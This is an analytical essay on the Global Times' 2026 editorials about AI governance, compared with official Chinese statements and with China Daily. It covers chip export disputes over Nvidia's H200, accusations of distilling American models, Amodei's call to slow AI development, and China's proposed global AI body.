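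In November, AI governance almost disappeared from the paper's editorials on the APEC summit in Shenzhen, although Trump was visiting China that week. The Global Times' *The Asia-Pacific is a realm for shared devt* (2026) mentions AI only in lists of new technologies and topics of discussion. The Global Times' *Looking forward to Asia-Pacific cooperation soaring high and far* (2026), published the next day, does not discuss AI governance. Neither editorial discusses a meeting between Trump and Xi. The lack of attention to AI governance is a little surprising because China had a result to publicize. Chen Xu, who chaired the APEC officials' meetings, had just announced an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

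### What the paper means by risk

The July editorial on Xi's speech mentions control of AI only once, in the second proposal. Otherwise it refers to "common security" in general terms and expresses concern about unequal access, ideological divisions and technological blockades. It omits a stronger line from the speech, quoted by People's Daily, that AI must always remain under human control.

The "nuclear energy" editorial, published on 22 July, borrows an analogy from a New York Times commentary, in which Americans treat advanced AI like nuclear weapons and guard it closely, while China treats it like nuclear energy and shares it. The writer argues that people accepted nuclear energy despite its dangers and managed those dangers through international standards, cooperation and safety regulation. The writer wants AI governed the same way, with more countries taking part and more outside scrutiny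 of the technology.

The nuclear analogy supports regulation better than openness. Governments license nuclear reactors, international inspectors check nuclear material, and exporters restrict uranium enrichment equipment. None of this resembles releasing a powerful model for anyone to download. The Global Times also points out that companies can copy and retrain AI models fairly cheaply, a good argument against relying on a blockade. But this also means that nobody can recall an open model if it turns out to be dangerous.

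The editorial's view of where danger comes from is also narrow. It says technology is neutral and "risks depend on how it is used". That covers criminals or armies misusing AI, but not loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The editorial says AI should remain "safe and controllable" but doesn't explain how openness would achieve this.

In September, GT Voice called for China and the United States to work under "one common safety framework". The Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) opens with a poll at a Yale event in which 93 percent of attendees, mostly chief executives, called AI safety threats real. The column agrees that the risks exist and says no country can solve them alone. As evidence that China is serious, it cites version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks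 and updates preventive measures as the technology changes. It does not say whether the common framework would require tests before release, limits on training or anything else that would affect companies.

### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging leading companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. Amodei also asked the US government to tighten chip controls on China and crack down on distillation.

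The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, identifies the response as an editorial. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes what is probably the same piece as a commentary circulated on WeChat, so its format is less certain than that of the July editorials. The writer said Amodei really wanted to curb China's AI and exclude the country from global governance, and that exclusion would increase "risks of loss of control". Here the newspaper does mention loss of control, but as a reason to include China rather than to slow down.

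The accusation is partly right. Amodei wrote that the proposed restrictions would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a passage quoted in the Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). But the essay's main proposal would slow American companies, and Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the same plan. A wish to contain China would explain the demands about chips and distillation well, but not why Amodei would want American laboratories to slow down too.

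The paper's news reports offered a commercial explanation. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that portraying AI as decisive for national security makes an AI company more politically important and raises its valuation. Liu also warned that the long-term risks should be taken seriously, a concession the "Cold War" headlines obscured.

The September staff investigation gathered evidence for this explanation. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and Amodei's essay appeared the day after those plans became public. The company had also committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service over ten years and, in mid-September, had not slowed its own work. This is good evidence that Anthropic had commercial interests at stake, but its warning could still be true. Liu Dian of Fudan University told the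 Global Times that safety tests and audits would burden small companies more than established ones. That burden is real, but the common safety framework that GT Voice recommended that same week would also impose it.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a news report rather than an editorial, quoted Chinese experts who said that American advocates of a slowdown and politicians who rejected a moratorium both wanted to contain China. The Russian state outlet Sputnik picked up the claim in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Almost any American decision would fit the claim, as with the Global Times's explanations of chip policy. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported a more persuasive argument, that winning the race would not protect the winner from AI's risks.

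### Supporters and critics of the Chinese proposal

WAICO has serious support outside China. *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025), an editorial in the science journal Nature, said that creating the organisation was in every country's interest and urged governments to join. Its reasons differ from those of the Global Times. It argued for a body to coordinate regulation because AI can fail unpredictably, help criminals and spread misinformation, and because the United States relied largely on companies to police themselves. The editorial appeared before the agreement existed, so its endorsement does not show that WAICO can coordinate regulation.

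Xiao argues that AI governance should address development as well as safety, because many poorer countries need better health care, farming and disaster warnings more urgently than debates about the most advanced models. Xiao also argues that restrictions on chips and computing power make it harder for these countries to catch up. This is a reasonable answer to critics who think talk of development only distracts from safety.

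Others see a bid for influence, and they can cite some Chinese texts. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, recommends a "land-grabbing" approach to AI markets in countries between the two powers, even at a loss. Di is a Renmin University professor who regularly talks to officials, so the proposal is advice, not policy. But Science and Technology Daily says WAICO will provide a platform for "Chinese technologies to empower the Global South". Supporters can reply that an open model gives its users more independence than a closed American service, because they can run and modify it without asking the developer. That argument is strongest for countries with their own hardware and engineers. If China supplies those too, it gains influence even if the model is free.

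Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor issue. Chen and Gu would answer that China already regulates AI at home. They point to official guidelines that call for risk monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, and to a Chinese evaluation of 38 models on 313 high-risk science and technology questions. They also quote a Tsinghua dean whose examples of public concern are "content security and data security", which reflects that the Chinese idea of AI safety includes control over what models say. China can cite such domestic rules against the charge that it ignores safety, but WAICO's members would still have to agree on which rules, if any, should apply abroad.

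## How closely do they follow official Chinese positions?

The Global Times agrees with Beijing on the substance of AI policy but often chooses its own timing, examples and tone. Hu Xijin, the editor until December 2021, used to say that the paper had two bosses, the government and the market. He thought both mattered equally in the long run, because the government would lose interest in a paper that ordinary people had stopped reading. Lin Mao cites this account in a 2024 chapter on the paper's coverage of the trade war.

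Hu also claimed that the paper prints what party officials think privately but don't say in public, which would make a harsh editorial a useful guide to official thinking. Outsiders can't check the claim, and it makes the paper sound important. Asia Society describes the Global Times as "not considered an authoritative source of insight" into the central leadership's views, and a retired Chinese ambassador once compared it to an angry toddler. Some scholars think the paper's stridency is useful to Beijing because it makes other state media look moderate. It could have that effect without disagreeing with the government about policy.

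The authorities have sometimes decided that the Global Times went too far. In May 2016 the Cyberspace Administration of China accused it of fabricating news about the United States, the South China Sea, North Korea and Hong Kong. The government also reprimanded it that year for discussing the use of force to take Taiwan, according to Mao. The Taiwan case suggests that under Hu the paper could be more hawkish than official policy, but it isn't evidence that the paper could have been softer. In 2019 the foreign ministry gave the Global Times a three-year contract to monitor social media abroad and draft response plans.

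Political control probably tightened after Hu left. Beijing reportedly wanted to strengthen the paper's "political guidance", and The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, linked the change to an effort to tone down language that had hurt China's image abroad. Hu had been both editor and party secretary, and two people now hold those posts. There is less evidence that the commentary became milder, and a December 2026 editorial still accused the US Congress of "McCarthy-style hysteria". Both rebukes date from Hu's time, so they aren't evidence of whether the current editors take fewer risks.

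### Three disputes from 2026

Global Times texts on three disputes show how far it repeats official wording, but they are too few to measure how often the paper departs from it. The text on distillation is also a news report rather than an editorial.

| Dispute | Official statement | Global Times text | Shared wording | What the paper added or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 sales | Foreign ministry, 15 January | Editorial, about 14 January | None | Added praise for Chinese chips; left out Beijing's own curbs on buying H200s |
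| Distillation | MOFCOM, 9 September | News report, 9 September | "Common practice", "double standard", "countermeasures" | Added experts' criticism and figures on the use of Chinese models |
| Remote-access rule | Foreign ministry, 17 November and 4 December | Editorial on export controls, 2 December | None of the ministry's main phrases | Added a warning to buyers in other countries; left out the rule's name and any threat of retaliation |

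Global Times kept closest to official language when it had a new statement to report, as in its July editorial on Xi's speech. It had no such statement in January.

### The H200: silence about Beijing's own limits

Global Times noted in its January editorial that Beijing had not yet responded officially to Washington's approval of H200 sales. The foreign ministry's later response added very little. When a reporter asked about the approval and the 25 percent charge, spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China had "made clear its position more than once" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on January 15, 2026*, 2026). ETO writes that Mao that month presented the US restrictions as part of a coercive policy, but her reply on 15 January was not that strong. The editorial's praise for self-reliance therefore followed long-standing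 policy rather than any new public instruction.

Beijing was already acting privately to limit purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) relayed reports on 8 January that officials had asked some Chinese companies to halt their orders. On 13 January, the day Washington approved the sales, officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. The same week, customs authorities told their agents that H200s could not enter the country. The officials gave no reasons for the instructions, which a source quoted in *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters report published by The Standard, called "basically a ban for now".

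The editorial mentions none of this. It complains that approval authority lies "entirely in US hands", which was true of export licences but misleading when Chinese customs was blocking imports. Global Times was following Western coverage of the chip at the time. On 11 January it had attacked Nvidia's reported demand for payment in advance, citing Western reports from 8 January, according to the South Korean outlet fnnews (2026). Its staff could easily have seen reports of the halted orders too, although a state newspaper had good reason to wait for an official position before discussing them.

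The editorial seems to hedge. It dismisses the H200 as "suboptimal", which would have suited a ban, but also calls cooperation "the greatest form of security", which would have suited large purchases. It ends by saying that China will advance whether the outside world chooses to "restrict" or "allow", without indicating that Beijing was the one imposing restrictions.

Beijing's position then shifted several times. In late January it reportedly authorised ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to import more than 400,000 H200 chips, according to Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026). When a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the approval, its spokesperson suggested asking "the relevant Chinese authorities", Longport reported. Officials also considered requiring companies to buy a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order, ETO found. A month later, a US enforcement official told Congress that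 Nvidia still hadn't sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

By July, Beijing was preparing to let leading AI companies buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. Companies would have to apply, stating how many they wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Analysts said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping to self-sufficiency (Feng, *Game-changer?*, 2026). By mid-July, only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to a US commerce official (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August, China approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case, but most of each company's allowance had to stay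 outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

The Global Times covered these months mainly as a problem for Nvidia and Washington. One of its March headlines quoted an analyst's view that Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional". In an April headline on the lack of sales, another analyst pointed to uncertain US policy and security concerns. The newspaper also ran *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), a short November report that relayed the foreign ministry's answer to a question about a Chinese university's reported H200 purchases. The headline carried the ministry's criticism of Washington, while the spokesperson's statement that she was "not aware of the specific situation" came at the end.

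The analyst's explanation in April was partly right. ETO reports that the US State Department had pushed for tighter conditions in early February, and CSIS's *Export Controls* attributes the poor outlook for shipments to restrictions by both governments. But a reader who knew only about the US restrictions would have misunderstood why the chips weren't arriving.

Critics can fairly object that the Global Times condemns American limits while Beijing imposes its own. A defender could reply that declining to buy a product is different from refusing to sell it to one country. China also had reason to be careful, because Washington had stopped H20 exports without warning in April 2025. According to ETO, Economic Daily, another state newspaper, made this argument in December 2025, warning that Chinese companies would still fear supply interruptions. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances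 self-reliance goals with AI growth* likewise describes a cautious policy of limiting imports while letting a few important developers buy.

That reply rebuts the charge of hypocrisy over discrimination, but it doesn't justify the editorial's appeal to "economic laws". Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or some $54 billion worth. Their own government was overriding that demand. Its application process, in which companies stated a quantity and purpose, also resembled the American licensing that the editorial criticised. The editorial's argument would have been stronger if it had openly defended Beijing's caution, as Economic Daily did.

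### Distillation: the ministry's case with extra evidence

On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. MOFCOM replied the next day that distillation was a common and neutral technique, that Washington was applying a double standard, and that China would take countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress its companies. The Global Times reported the reply shortly before midnight in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

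The first part of their report follows the ministry's case almost point by point. Chen and Li then write in their own words that the US advisory "provided no evidence", and quote a Beijing researcher who thought Washington was manufacturing a reason for further sanctions. They also cite figures showing that Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 19 weeks running on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. These figures are evidence that the models are popular, but they don't show how the companies trained them.

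The double-standard charge is harder to dismiss. MOFCOM had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, and nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. But developers of open models permit such use, while the American complaint is about closed models and how Chinese companies got access to them.

Global Times's earlier reporting explains that complaint. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) described Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese companies had set up more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and sent its Claude models over 16 million prompts. MOFCOM's point that distillation is normal doesn't answer an accusation about fake accounts. Chen and Zhang countered that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors who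 accused it of using their books without permission. The settlement damages Anthropic's standing to complain about theft, but the accounts could still have been fraudulent.

Chen and Zhang also quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who wanted global rules to distinguish legitimate innovation from "malicious infringement". Tian defended the Chinese companies, but his remark leaves room for some distillation to be wrong. The ministry's September statement, as the paper relayed it, made no such distinction, so the expert quoted in this news report gave readers a more useful idea than the official line did.

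### The remote-access rule and the "iron curtain"

Officials responded to the remote-access rule within a day. On 17 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said they ran counter to understandings between the two governments, Xinhua reported. MOFCOM threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 December, Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to an AFP report carried by Dunya News, *Beijing warns against tech 'iron curtain' of export controls* (2026).

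Two days before that second remark, the Global Times published the editorial *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026). It responds to the congressional questioning of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and discusses export controls in general, without naming the remote-access rule. It uses none of Guo's main phrases and contains no threat of retaliation. Its closest image to an iron curtain is a mocking one of American politicians who want to "hurry up and shut the door".

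On substance, the two are closest when they discuss other countries. Guo objected that Washington interferes with normal trade between China and its partners. The Global Times editorial turned this into advice for those partners. Computing systems last for years, it argued, so buyers who can't predict whether US licensing rules will affect maintenance or expansion should look for another supplier sooner. This argument is more practical than the ministry's, and a data centre owner in Malaysia might well take it seriously. But it works only if Chinese companies have enough good chips to sell abroad, which the editorial does not discuss.

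The editorial also uses ruder language than the ministry. Guo called the abuse of export controls "unpopular", while the writer called the argument in Washington "absurd". Huang had argued that restricting American suppliers gives Huawei a protected home market, which is close to the paper's own claim that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. The writer still dismissed his position as zero-sum because he wanted Americans to get the best chips first. Beijing's limits on the H200 also protect Huawei's home market, but the editorial doesn't mention them, and neither did the January one.

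The December text is nevertheless closer to Beijing's actual policy than the January one. It accepts that advanced computing power matters and that China should benefit from cooperation, but says key capabilities must rest on research and manufacturing that China can sustain itself. This fairly describes a policy that lets companies buy some H200s while pushing them towards domestic chips. AFP reported some support for it, including a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that the company was training its next Qwen model on its own chips. But AFP also said the latest US restrictions had reportedly slowed some Chinese models, which the editorial omits from its account of a narrowing gap.

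Beijing does not oppose export controls in principle either. According to the same AFP report, it has proposed its own for Chinese AI tools trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking. Guo's complaint about the "abuse" of controls is consistent with this, but the editorial's broader argument, that restricting exports ends up weakening the country that does it, would also apply to the Chinese proposal.

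### What China Daily had already said

A comparison with China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, shows roughly which of these arguments are particular to the Global Times. The comparison is imperfect because China Daily's pieces on the H200 are signed and its editorial on distillation came out a month before MOFCOM's September statement. Even so, several ideas that look characteristic of the Global Times appeared in China Daily first.

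Five weeks before the January editorial, Wang (2025) called the American decision "not a goodwill gesture but a calculated adjustment" in *Trump's H200 approval shows the limits of US tech decoupling*. The Global Times writer likewise denied that it was "goodwill" and attributed it to "meticulous calculation". Wang also argued that the controls had pushed Chinese firms to develop their own chips and might lose American companies the Chinese market. A day earlier, Li (2025) had been more restrained in *Market will tell how Nvidia's AI chips will fare*, linking the approval to calmer trade relations while noting that the controls remained firmly in place.

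The China Daily editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) accused Washington of blaming China for distillation while letting American companies distil Chinese models. It cited a new voluntary US framework that exempted Chinese open models from government safety tests. The editorial called this an "implicit admission" that Chinese AI had become too important to ignore. The Global Times had used nearly the same phrase, "implicit acknowledgment", about the H200 approval.

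The foreign ministry's language was not new either. China Daily used "economic coercion" for US chip restrictions in July 2025, sixteen months before Guo applied it to the remote-access rule. Because such phrases are common, a match between a ministry statement and an editorial is poor evidence that one office instructed the other. Writers at both newspapers could have picked them up from years of official briefings.

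The remaining difference is mostly in tone. China Daily's distillation editorial is sarcastic about American politics, but its main argument is that US policy contradicts itself. The Global Times's December editorial relies more on ridicule, starting with a headline about letting the lawmakers "fuss".
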